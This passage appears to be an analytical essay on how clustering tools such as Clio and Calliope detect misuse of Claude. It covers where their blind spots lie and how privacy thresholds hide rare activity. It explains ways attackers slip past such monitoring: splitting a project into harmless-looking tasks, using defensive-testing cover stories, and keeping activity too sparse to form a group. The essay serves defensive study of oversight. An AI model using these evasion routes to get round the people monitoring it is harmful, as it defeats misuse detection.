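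Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which accompanied these studies, warns against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. The instructions for naming groups slightly favour names that describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. For measurement, Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories.

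The bias towards alarming names is reasonable when a person will check the conversations, because a false alarm then does less harm than a missed case. It is a bigger problem for outside researchers, who never see the conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the descriptions of the conversation groups misleading.

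It is harder to tell how much grouping contributes to the cases in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to surveillance. One was an apparently Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic describes the operation's tools, targets and methods in detail, but not how the company first noticed it. The 2024 cases are still the clearest public evidence that grouping finds misuse.

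Language models now do more of the sorting. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues at Google, 2026) uses no embeddings. A language model summarises each text and picks keywords, and a program counts the keywords. The model then proposes a list of subjects based on the most common keywords and assigns each summary to one. Cohen and colleagues argue that embeddings are weak at discovering topics that arose after the embedding model was trained.

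Calliope cost about $175 to run on a collection of more than a million short requests, compared with $40 for Urania, an earlier Google system that uses embeddings. A language model matching sample texts to the right group description did much better with Calliope's groups than with Urania's. But the six test collections contained material such as banking questions and film reviews, so the results don't show whether Calliope would find more misuse.

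### Misuse that forms no group

Sorting by subject works best when many similar conversations are harmful. Suppose a group of 1,000 conversations about chemistry homework includes five from people who want to make a poison. Each has a 1 in 20 chance of being among the 50 summaries that Claude reads to name the group. The chance that at least one is included is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Even then, the name probably won't mention poison, because the instructions require a name that reflects most of the summaries. The average concern rating would barely change either. If the five conversations score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.02. Staff could find the five by sorting individual conversations by rating, but they would then be relying on a judgment of content, and the groups wouldn't help.

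Some real misuse is probably spread across ordinary subjects. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' conversations through Claude and trained models on the answers. Those conversations would presumably cover whatever the customers asked about.

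Anthropic also attributed more than 151 million exchanges to the Chinese company Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, and said they involved more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Counting messages per account might reveal such an operation without any information about the subjects of the conversations.

An attacker can also divide one harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an espionage operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the attackers gave Claude "small, seemingly innocent tasks" and posed as a security firm doing defensive tests.

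Clio's summarising model is instructed to assume neither good nor bad faith. Its summary of one of these tasks might therefore repeat the cover story, and Clio would then group the conversation with genuine security work. To find such an operation, an overseer would have to connect the attacker's different tasks, but Clio groups similar tasks from different people.

The summaries limit what Clio can find in other ways. Leaving out proper nouns protects privacy, but it also removes the name of a company that a hundred fake reviews praise. A summary of the subject may omit an unusual prompt format that several accounts share. Staff can ask Claude to summarise the user's style of prompting instead, but they need a reason to try it.

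### What privacy limits hide

Outside researchers can't see small groups, because Anthropic drops them or merges them with others. The company plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially in future studies. That will protect people better, but it will also hide more of the unusual activity researchers might want to see.

Calliope and Urania can go further and offer differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. For any set of possible results:

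P(with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(without it) + δ

P is the probability that the published result falls in that set, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Suppose a topic would never appear in the results without one particular conversation. P(without it) is then 0, so including the conversation can make the topic appear with a probability of at most δ. Cohen and colleagues set δ to one in a million. For ten such conversations and an ε of 1, applying the rule ten times gives a limit of:

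δ × (1 + e + e² + … + e⁹) ≈ 0.013

A kind of misuse that occurs in only ten conversations would therefore appear in the published list at most about 1.3% of the time. The privacy guarantee is meant to hide rare topics, since they might identify someone, so a list with strong privacy can't also be used to detect rare misuse. A company that wants both has to run a separate search with weaker privacy limits and strict control over who sees the results, as Anthropic does.

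### How much misuse goes unnoticed

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published how often these systems miss misuse. The nearest figures are for Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flagged 31% of the conversations in a group that Clio named "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes". Some of the other 69% may have been within the rules, so the figure doesn't show how much misuse the classifiers missed.

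Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of groups secret, because knowing it could help people work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own group.

A company could estimate part of the missing rate by having people read a random sample from the groups that nobody chose to investigate. If n conversations contain no misuse, the highest rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from:

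(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the readers found no cases in 3,000 conversations, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in every million. They would also miss a spam network like the one Clio found, because each of its conversations would look harmless on its own.
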